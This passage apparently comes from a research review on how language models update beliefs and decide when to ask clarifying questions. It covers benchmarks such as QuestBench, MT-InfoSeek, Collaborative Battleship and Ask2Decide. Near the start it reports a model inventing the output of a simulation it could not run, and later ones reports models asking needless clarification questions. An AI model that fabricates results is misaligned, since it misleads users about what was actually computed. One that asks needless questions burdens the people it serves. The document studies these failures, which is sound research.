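| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0 | 1.5 | 7.1 | about 0 |

With reasoning alone, the model could not run a simulation, so it made up the output of one and became 85% sure of a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins whose correct probabilities added up to 42%. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and matched the ideal agent. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, recognised that it could not run code and went straight to approximations without inventing any output.

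### Beliefs over many turns

BayesBench tracks a model's beliefs over up to 100 turns. In its simplest task, the model sees one coin flip per turn and predicts the next. After t flips, the ideal estimate of the probability of heads is (1 + number of heads) / (2 + t), which for 7 heads in 10 flips gives 8/12, or 0.67. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All are old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers read their answers from token probabilities, without letting the models reason first.

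Most models updated their probabilities in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Some of the overshoot may come from the wording of the prompt, which was "Predict the next flip". A model that is 75% sure of heads can reasonably put nearly all its probability on the answer "heads", since that is the better prediction.

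A second task measured how well models learned about a person separately from how well they used that knowledge. A model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted how that user would rate another film. Larger models identified the user's type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The ideal agent had an advantage here because it knew the full spread of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. In another task about social conflicts, models that replied to the person telling the story favoured that person more than models that only read the same account did.

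Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found that language models get worse at updating their beliefs as a strategic game goes on. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, open models from 2024 and 2025, on repeated two-player games, on a form of poker, and on The Chameleon, a game in which one player secretly lacks a word that the others know. After each move, they compared the change in the model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule required. For beliefs read by a probe, the correlation between the two changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 of the other two. In the repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later too small.

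Part of this decline may come from measuring beliefs as percentages. Evidence that favours one possibility by four to one moves a belief from 50% to 80%, but a belief of 98% only to 99.5%. Late in a game, an error of one percentage point can therefore hide a correct update.

The order of the evidence can also affect a language model's beliefs, although it makes no difference to an ideal agent when the hidden state is fixed. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a standard statistical model reached the same final estimate whatever the order of the observations, while a language model's final estimate could change with the order.

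### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

An agent can choose badly because its belief is wrong or because it fails to act on a belief that is right. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split regret into these two parts. Let L be the expected cost of an action, calculated with the correct probabilities. Then

belief loss = L(best action given the model's stated belief) − L(best action)

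choice loss = L(model's action) − L(best action given the model's stated belief)

Belief loss and choice loss add up to the total regret. Suppose the true chance that the zookeeper's animal needs water is 30%. Building the pool costs 2, and leaving it out costs 3 on average. If a model gives a probability of 10% and leaves the pool out, it has a belief loss of 1 and no choice loss. If it correctly gives 30% but still leaves the pool out, it has a choice loss of 1 and no belief loss. If it gives 10% but builds the pool, the belief loss of 1 and a choice loss of −1 add up to zero, which suggests that its action did not depend on the probability it gave.

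Sun and colleagues gave models a set of past cases with known outcomes, each described by up to five yes/no features. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the probability of the outcome in a new case and for a decision under nine cost settings. With zero or one feature, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had no regret when they used reasoning. With more features, they incurred some loss, mainly because their beliefs were wrong. Some of this loss reflects an ambiguity in the task. The outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the models' loss from wrong beliefs was smaller when the researchers scored them as if the outcome depended on which features were present.

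GPT-5.5 without reasoning made poor choices even in the simplest cases, where its stated beliefs were not the main source of loss. When given the correct probability and asked only for the decision, it chose the best action 87–90% of the time, whereas with reasoning it did so reliably.

The strategic games show the same weakness on a larger scale. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the belief that the probe found. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu report that the gap is narrower in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

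### Do models react too little or too much?

Published results on the size of updates appear to contradict one another. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that base models, which have had the initial training on text but not the later training that makes a chat assistant, update too little. For example, they measured how much more probable a model rated a certain remark when the speaker was a fan of Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, then checked how far the remark shifted the model's odds between the two authors. On a logarithmic scale, the shifts were only 0.30 to 0.48 times as large as Bayes' rule required.

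He et al. found that models' beliefs tended to become entrenched as they reasoned. A judge model estimated how confident GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and four other models were at successive points in their reasoning about forecasts, disputed opinions and paper reviews. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for disputed opinions. When M is 0.10, a belief that starts 30 percentage points higher than another rises by 3 points more per step. In forecasting, set-ups with a larger M also tended to be less accurate.

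In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found that newer models over-reacted to evidence. They showed the models up to 16 real experimental results, one at a time, and asked after each how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-30B all changed their probabilities by more than the eventual outcomes justified. Qwen3-30B without reasoning over-reacted most, with updates about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. When it changed the odds by a factor of 10, it should have changed them by a factor of about 1.35.

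Some of the conflict comes from the methods. A slope below 1 means under-reaction in Imran and colleagues' study, which plots the model's update against the correct one, but over-reaction in Igoe and colleagues' study, which plots the outcomes against the model's update. Random error in the quantity on the horizontal axis flattens both slopes, so noise could exaggerate under-reaction in the first study and over-reaction in the second. Imran and colleagues also suspect that their test sentences affected the results, because updates were smallest when the model assigned the evidence itself a very low probability.

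Noise cannot explain the entrenchment, because noise lowers M and He and colleagues found M above zero. The difference in task is more important. Their models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so the result concerns how a model elaborates a view it already has. The same model could become entrenched while reasoning and still over-react to new data. A model may also hold a firm view from the start but express it cautiously at first, which a judge would mistake for growing confidence. In simulated laboratory work, Akke and colleagues tested models that had both background knowledge and incoming data, and found over-reaction even after correcting for noise.

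The best evidence that measurement matters comes from *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which varied the form of the evidence within the same models. The study gave nine open models (8 to 397 billion parameters) the results of 64 coin flips, either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails. It then added new flips and calculated how many flips the earlier belief was worth, based on how little the new ones changed it. The answer should be 64 in both forms, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the full record and from 9 to 151 for the count. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

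These differences are large enough to produce both faults. Suppose half of the 64 flips were heads, as are 12 of the next 16. The ideal estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If a model gives the first 64 flips the weight of only 9, its estimate jumps to 0.65, and if it gives them the weight of 151, its estimate reaches only 0.52. Changing the question had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues told a model the coin's rate directly, no amount of new evidence moved its answer to one question, but under another question with the same correct answer, it gave the rate the weight of 54 flips. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the 64 flips the weight of between 58 and 67 in either form.

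Differences in measurement and task can therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not the over-reaction of the newest models, which had reasoning switched on in the biology test. The contrast with ProteinWorld suggests that these models have trouble judging how informative a result is. ProteinWorld's prompt states how probable each result is for each protein, and reasoning models apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly. In the biology test, the models had to judge for themselves how informative a result from one drug or cell line was about another. In the drug experiments, for instance, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and too much to broad summaries of gene activity that were only indirectly relevant.

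## Noticing what is missing and knowing when to stop asking

A player of Twenty Questions knows from the start that a fact is missing. But people who give a model a task often leave something out without saying so, and the model can fill the gap with an assumption and produce an answer that looks complete. To avoid this, the model has to notice that more than one answer fits the facts it has, work out which further facts would decide between them, and stop asking once it has those facts.

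### Underspecified tasks as variables and constraints

Researchers can define what is missing exactly if they write a task as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, a range of values for each, constraints that link them, some values already known and a target variable that the agent must work out. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, give a simple example. Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the target, then

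y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1

The task is underspecified because y depends on x₀, which nobody has stated. An ambiguous request, by contrast, can be read in more than one way. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out that ambiguity is easier to detect because the competing readings are present in the request, while nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing.

A set of facts is sufficient if learning them would determine the target, whatever their values turn out to be. It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller set is sufficient. The number of facts in a minimal sufficient set, k, measures how underspecified the problem is.

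Suppose an agent knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. The agent can find out whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these facts are always enough to identify the animal. For instance, an egg-laying animal without feathers could be a turtle or a shark. The problem therefore has k = 3, but some animals need fewer facts. Gills alone identify the shark, while the turtle needs all three facts to rule out the shark, dolphin and penguin. The paper gives the penguin as its three-fact case, but the penguin needs three facts only if the agent asks about feathers last, because feathers alone identify it.

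In Twenty Questions, two questions that each halve the list would be enough. Here the agent has to choose from a fixed set of facts, and those facts may not divide the possibilities so evenly.

### One missing fact: QuestBench

Every incomplete problem in QuestBench has k = 1, and the model picks its question from a list. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether Alice has another property. The planning problems involve stacking blocks whose starting arrangement is only partly known. The mathematics problems are school exercises, written in words or as equations, with one quantity removed. Some planning problems are complete, and for those the right choice is "No questions needed."

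Li, Kim and Wang ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the models are old. The best scores were 99% on the equations and 94% on the word problems, but only 50% in logic (OpenAI's o1-preview) and 47% in planning (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). A simple search program that looked up to ten steps deep scored 99.8% in logic and 93.9% in planning. In the planning problems, models also tended not to choose "not sure", even though it was one of the options.

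To test whether the models simply couldn't solve the problems, the researchers put the missing fact back and kept only the problems each model then solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score for choosing questions in planning rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, while GPT-4o's score in logic stayed at 27.4%. The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter removed hardly any problems. A true/false answer is easy to guess, and a model had to solve only one of several completed versions of each problem.

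### Several missing facts: MT-InfoSeek

MT-InfoSeek, the test suite presented in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), extends the idea to as many as four missing facts. It has 5,251 problems and 9,006 task instances, where an instance is a problem together with one hidden answer. Each logic problem, for example, appears once with "true" as the answer and once with "false", so a model gains nothing by guessing the likelier one. Apart from 405 games of Twenty Questions, the instances come from four structured domains:

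| Domain | Facts the agent can ask for | What it must determine | Problems | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether Alice has a certain property | Whether she has another property | 600 | 1,200 |
| Mathematics | Quantities in a set of equations | The target quantity | 3,480 | 3,480 |
| Biology | Whether a gene is active at the start | The state in which a gene network, or one gene in it, settles | 800 | 2,326 |
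| Medicine | Symptoms, history and test results | The recommendation at the end of a clinical decision tree | 370 | 1,595 |

The suite's central measure is final sufficiency. A run counts as sufficient if the facts the model gathered leave only one possible answer, whether or not the model gives that answer. Accuracy alone would reward lucky guesses and background knowledge. On the medical benchmark MediQ, Qwen3-30B chose the right option in 58–69% of cases from the opening information alone, compared with 86–91% with the full record.

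When given all the missing facts, the models checked answered at least 80% of the logic problems correctly, and several answered nearly all of them. Lack of reasoning ability therefore does not explain most of the failures in logic.

### How much is missing, and which facts

The researchers first asked models only to estimate k, using logic problems with one to three missing facts. The models answered 0 for 0.6% of problems, so they nearly always recognised that something was missing. But every problem in this test was incomplete, so the result doesn't show that they can tell incomplete problems from complete ones.

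The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

In a separate test, models had to name the missing facts without solving the problem. GPT-5 chose exactly the right set for 31.0% of problems with one missing fact and 17.5% with three. With one missing fact, it included the right one 64.5% of the time but often added unnecessary ones. Gemini 3 Flash did better with one missing fact, at 69.5%, but fell to 22.0% with two.

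Telling the models the true k had a limited effect. Gemini 3 Flash improved to 34.5% with two missing facts. GPT-5 rose to 58.5% with one, where the hint stopped it from adding extra facts, but stayed at 16.5% with three. Poor estimates of k therefore explain only part of the difficulty. The scoring may also contribute, because it accepts only one designated set per problem, and 96.8% of the logic problems have more than one minimal sufficient set. In the interactive test, the researchers barred questions about the alternative sets.

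### Stopping too early and too late

In the full interaction, a model could ask for one fact per turn, for up to ten turns, and decided when to answer. In logic, a program gave truthful but unhelpful replies. Whenever several replies were consistent with the hidden answer, it gave the one that left the most possibilities open.

| Model | Enough facts, k = 1 | Enough facts, k = 3 | Correct answer, k = 3 | Questions per run, k = 3 | Kept asking after it had enough, k = 3 |
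|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning | 97.8% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.8% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 4.7 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 71.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

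GPT-5 gathered enough facts in 95.5% of the hardest runs, although it could rarely say in advance exactly which facts it needed. Each reply helps a model work out which facts still matter, and spare turns allow for some mistakes. In logic and biology, models often gathered more of what they needed when they asked a fixed number of questions over several turns instead of all at once.

The two Gemini models usually answered too soon, but this is partly hidden in their accuracy scores because lucky guesses count as correct. Gemini 3 Flash had enough facts in 40.5% of runs. If it was right in all of those and guessed in the rest, half of the guesses would be right and its total accuracy would be about 70%, close to the measured 67.5%.

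The models that gathered enough facts often kept asking questions. GPT-5 did so in 81.5% of the runs with three missing facts. MT-InfoSeek doesn't penalize extra questions, so a model can safely ask one more to make sure, but a real user would have to answer it. How often models do this also depends on how hard it is to tell that they have enough facts. In the gene networks, GPT-5 asked unnecessary questions in at most 8.1% of runs.

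A model that stops asking too early in one domain does not necessarily do so in another. When four facts were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough to determine the final state of a gene network in 90.6% of runs, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5 and 10.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the original mathematics problems were easy for every model. In a harder set with longer chains of equations, GPT-5-mini still gathered enough facts every time, while Qwen3-30B asked only 1.1 questions on average when it needed four facts.

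The best evidence that early stopping causes failures comes from an experiment on logic problems with three missing facts. If a model tried to answer before asking three questions, the harness rejected the answer and prompted it to ask again. Qwen3-30B's sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 56.0% to 65.7%. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which seldom stopped early, showed no clear change. Because the rule reveals the minimum number of questions, the results show what the models can do when corrected rather than how they behave unprompted. Even with this rule, Qwen3-30B asked for the wrong facts in almost half of its runs.

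The standard prompts reminded models that the information might be incomplete. Without this reminder, sufficiency fell by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B in logic and by 13.7 for Qwen3-30B in the gene networks. Removing it made no measurable difference for GPT-5-mini. Users rarely add such a reminder, so smaller models probably do worse in ordinary use than in these tests. All the models tested are older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

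### Why giving up costs more than a wrong first question

A model that wastes a question loses one turn but can keep asking, which it can't do once it has answered. In the logic runs, 12 of 14 models gathered enough facts at similar rates whether their first useful question came first or second. The rates differed by at most 5 percentage points for those 12 models and by at most 10 for all 14. The comparison includes only runs in which the model asked a useful question by its second turn, so it shows that one wasted question does little harm, but not whether several would.

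When one fact was missing, models that asked better questions in the first three turns were more likely to gather enough information (a correlation of 0.60). When three facts were missing, that correlation fell to −0.05, while the correlation between the number of turns and gathering enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. Part of this change is automatic, because a model that stops after two questions cannot have collected three facts.

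The models' reasoning before the first question may help explain why some runs recover. Runs were more likely to succeed when a larger share of the facts the model considered asking about were ones it needed. The odds of gathering enough facts were about 1.7 times as high for each standard deviation increase in that share. General remarks that more information was needed had almost no relation to success.

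### The order of questions in clinical decision trees

The medical problems come from 59 published diagnostic procedures, each written as a decision tree. For pelvic pain, the first step is to establish whether the pain is acute or chronic, which determines the next examination. Later steps can include a pregnancy test and a laparoscopy, which is surgery to look inside the abdomen. An agent that skips ahead may therefore request a test that isn't relevant to the patient.

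Models did better when they followed the order of the tree, even among runs in which they eventually gathered every necessary fact. With three missing facts, GPT-5-mini gave the right recommendation in 82.0% of these runs when its order was correct and 61.7% when it was not. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 69.6% and 50.0%. These groups are small, with 23 to 61 runs each.

Asking in the right order may not cause the better answers, since the order would make no difference to an ideal agent. A model that knows the procedure is likely both to ask in the right order and to know which recommendation follows. In another version of the experiment, the prompt contained all 59 trees. GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. Among its runs with every necessary fact, the gap between orders shrank, with accuracy at 97.9% for the right order and 93.3% for the wrong one. This suggests that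 knowledge of the procedure explains much of the effect for that model. For gpt-oss-20B, a gap of about 12 points between the right and wrong order remained.

In a clinic, the order of questions and tests also matters because they differ greatly in cost and risk, which the scores leave out. MT-InfoSeek counts asking how long pain has lasted and performing a laparoscopy as one step each.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

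A model can also answer too soon when the user is going to supply the missing facts anyway. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarising into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model could ask, wait or attempt an answer.

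All 15 models did worse when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average. The rewording did not cause the drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were affected about as much as the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

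The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. They tended to propose a full solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep building on that solution even when new facts contradicted it.

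An attempt to fix the problem supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single list. When the user restated every piece at the end of the conversation, it scored 76.6. That final message contained all the facts, so the remaining gap must have come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Repeating the known pieces on every turn is more practical, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last, but it raised the score only to 65.3. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the drop may be a different size in current models.

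### How often deployed agents ask

The best usage figures come from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. They cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions republished by MarketNews. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Both rates rose with goal complexity, but the clarification rate rose faster.

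These figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. In Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), seek diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). Humans most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Claude could probably have asked for that context in at least some of those cases.

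A model can also ask about the wrong things in ordinary conversation, where there is no list of facts to choose from. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurant recommendations in Mumbai without mentioning the restriction. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, and learned of the restriction with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals before asking about dietary needs in its fifth question.

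Models also ask questions they don't need to. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on questions about financial tables. Some were incomplete, such as a request for a company's loss when the table listed two years. When the prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the incomplete questions and 41% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in the dataset are incomplete, so roughly six in seven of its requests were unnecessary. With training, a model can get better at telling incomplete questions from clear ones, but simply making it ask more does not help. When a prompt forced the model to ask every time, its answers scored 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 when it always answered straight away.

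## Asking for what changes the decision

In tests such as QuestBench, the answer depends on every missing fact. In real planning, many more facts are unknown, and most of them would not change what anyone does. In the zookeeper example, the bird question gave a full bit of information but had no value for the decision. A good questioner therefore has to work out what it would do differently after each possible answer. Collaborative Battleship and a set of planning tasks called Ask2Decide test this, because researchers can score the questions separately from the actions that follow.

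### Collaborative Battleship

Grand and colleagues turned Battleship into a game for two partners, a Captain and a Spotter. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. The Captain sees only the tiles already fired at. On each turn, the Captain either fires at another tile or asks the Spotter a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only "yes" or "no". The Captain has 15 questions and 40 shots, and tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible.

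The game grew out of a simpler test. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024) compared single questions about a partly revealed board. People asked questions that could have given them new information 97% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4 under its best prompt. GPT-4's questions were worth an average of 0.77 bits when the prompt described the board and 0.60 when it didn't, so the model made little use of the board.

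### Information from an answerer who makes mistakes

A Spotter can misread the board or the question. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, and the Captain thinks the true answer is "yes" with probability p, the expected information gain is

EIG(q) = H₂(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H₂(ε)

where H₂(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The first term is the Captain's uncertainty about the answer it will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the Spotter's mistakes and reveals nothing about the board.

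With an error rate of 10%, H₂(0.1) is 0.469. A question that splits the possibilities evenly then yields 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the most any yes/no question can yield. If the Captain gives "yes" only a 10% chance, it will hear "yes" with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The entropy of that is 0.680, so the question yields 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. With a perfect Spotter, the two questions would yield 1 and 0.469 bits. Errors remove more than half of the narrow question's information because half of the "yes" answers the Captain hears will be mistakes.

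The belief update changes too. The Captain multiplies the weight of every board that fits the answer by 0.9 and of every other board by 0.1, then rescales. With the eight animals, a "yes" to "Is it a bird?" would leave each bird at 0.225 and each mammal at 0.025. Because no weight drops to zero, later answers can correct a wrong one.

There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, or 30 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Fifteen questions can remove at most 0.531 bits each, about 8 bits in total, so most of what a Captain learns has to come from its shots.

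### Which question, which shot, and when to ask

Grand and colleagues added three calculations to the language models. All three use a program that keeps a large sample of boards consistent with the visible tiles and reweights them after each answer.

- To choose a question, the model proposes up to ten and translates each into a short Python program. Running that program on the sampled boards gives p, and the harness asks the question with the highest expected information gain.
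- To choose a shot, the program adds up, for each hidden tile, the weights of the boards that have a ship there. It fires at the tile with the highest total.
- To decide between asking and shooting, the program compares the best shot's chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the chance it expects after hearing the answer to the best question. It asks if the second number is higher.

Suppose the best tile has a 40% chance of a hit, and the Captain can ask a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. "Yes" would raise that tile's chance to 70%, while "no" would make a different tile the best at 40%. The expected chance of a hit after asking is 55%, and 0.95 × 55% is about 52%, which is above 40%, so the Captain asks. If the same tile would be best after either answer, its expected chance after asking is still 40%, since a rational agent can't expect its belief to move in one direction.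 Multiplying by 0.95 gives 38%, so the Captain shoots, however many bits of information the answer would provide.

This last calculation is a value-of-information test for the next shot only. It evaluates only the most informative question, so it can miss a less informative one that would improve the next shot more.

### Better questions, but hardly better play

The targeting score below is the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship tiles found. A player who finds all 12 ship tiles in 24 shots scores 0.67. GPT-5 was the Spotter for every model. The 0.53-bit ceiling is based on a 10% error rate for GPT-5, which is slightly pessimistic because its error rate in a separate test was about 6%.

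| Captain | Added calculations | Bits per question | Questions per game | Questions that could reveal nothing | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 0.35 | 8.2 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Program that never asks | Shot | – | 0 | – | 0.614 |
| Llama-4-Scout | None | 0.24 | 14.9 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Question | 0.47 | 14.8 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shot | 0.27 | 14.3 | 14.6% | 0.685 |
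| Llama-4-Scout | All three | 0.49 | 15.0 | 0% | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.30 | 14.1 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | Question | 0.48 | 14.3 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o | Shot | 0.35 | 12.0 | 6.2% | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o | All three | 0.51 | 15.0 | 0% | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.47 | 8.0 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-5 | Question and shot | 0.50 | 7.2 | 0% | 0.722 |

With the question calculation, Llama-4-Scout gained as many bits per question as GPT-5 and asked nearly twice as many questions. But it fired at the wrong tiles, so its targeting score was little more than half of GPT-5's. Choosing its shots for it raised the score to 0.685, even with its original, poor questions.

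A program that asked nothing and always fired at the tile most likely to be a hit did as well as the average of the 42 human players, who asked about eight questions a game. Human pairs who asked more questions scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.68), though keener players may have both asked more and aimed more carefully. Questions help a Captain that uses the answers well. When the program chose the shots, Llama-4-Scout's own questions raised the score by 0.07 compared with asking nothing, and better questions added another 0.06.

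Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all 15 questions at the start, whereas people and GPT-5 saved some for later. The third calculation spread the questions out in a similar way. A question such as "Is the orange ship vertical?" is probably most useful just after a first hit, when the answer determines which neighbouring tile to try.

Grand and colleagues also compared games played on the same board, counting the Captain who needed fewer shots as the winner. Llama-4-Scout on its own beat people in 8% of these comparisons and never beat GPT-5. With all three calculations, it beat people in 82% and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the question and shot calculations, perhaps because its reasoning already does something equivalent.

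The approach also worked in *Guess Who?*, with 100 characters, eight questions and a single guess. When the program chose each question and the final guess, GPT-4o's success rose from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. Both games suit the approach because a program can use the rules to list or sample the possibilities.

### How well models answer

Grand and colleagues took 931 questions with agreed answers from the same games and put them to 15 models. Human Spotters had answered 92.5% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to follow the answer format. The other 14 models' accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini, hardly better than a coin toss, to 92.8% for OpenAI's o3.

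About 41% of the questions depended on the course of the game or were vague or ambiguous. For example, "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" makes sense only to someone who knows which ship the players were discussing. People answered these questions almost as accurately as plain ones (91.9% against 92.8%), while GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 72.8% on plain questions to 60.4% on these. When the models reasoned step by step and wrote a Python program to compute the answer, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's rose from 75.2% to 90.9%.

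Some human answers don't fit a model of random error. One Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the Spotter said "yes", which led the Captain to fire at a tile that held the green ship. Another Captain, after a run of misses, wrote "you lied" in the next question. A fixed error rate doesn't account for how people adjust their answers to what would help, or their trust to how the last answers turned out.

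### Planning with facts that only the operator knows

In Battleship, nearly everything about the hidden board is relevant to some later shot, so the number of bits of information a question yields is a reasonable rough guide to its value. It is a poorer guide in planning, where one delivery deadline may require a new route and another may make no difference.

Ask2Decide, which Tang and colleagues released in November 2026, consists of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, rostering nurses and scheduling aircraft landings. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. The answerer, called the operator, knows facts about today that the records lack, for example that a truck has broken down or a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator and run an optimisation solver before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise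 it up to twice.

The operator responds only to questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply and can't collect every fact at once. A sensible newcomer to a real office would probably ask that question first, so the test is stricter than many real conversations.

A plan's loss ℓ is 1 if nobody could carry it out under the true conditions. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The minimax regret of a fact h is then

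Δ(h) = min over x of max{ℓ(x without h), ℓ(x with h)}

where x ranges over all possible plans. For each plan, one takes the worse of its losses in two worlds, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. The regret is the loss of the plan whose worse case is mildest.

Suppose a driver might have to return by 10:00. The shortest route is 100 km but gets back too late, and the shortest route that meets the deadline is 120 km. The 100 km route has a loss of 0 without the deadline and 1 with it. The 120 km route has a loss of 0.2 without the deadline and 0 with it. The 120 km route has the smaller worst-case loss, so the minimax regret of not knowing about the deadline is 0.2.

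In a dial-a-ride task, the agent plans door-to-door trips for two vehicles. The records have vehicle 1 returning by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The two deadlines look equally important, and if each were as likely to hold as not, learning either would give the agent one bit of information. But vehicle 2's deadline doesn't change which plan is best. Tang and colleagues included 95 facts like this as controls. An agent that asks about everything should learn them as often as it learns facts that do change the best plan.

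How much a fact matters also depends on what the agent already knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 when the agent has only the records, but 0.007 once it knows all the other facts. With the same added knowledge, the regret of a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent therefore cannot rank the unknowns once at the start and work down the list.

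Minimax regret uses no probabilities, so it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. An agent with few questions left should care how likely each possibility is, and the value of information takes this into account.

### What the agents found out

The four models in the main test interacted with a simulated operator that Tang and colleagues had tuned to behave like people. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plan was infeasible in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they did not.

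| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Learned facts that mattered | Learned look-alikes | Loss, all facts given | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

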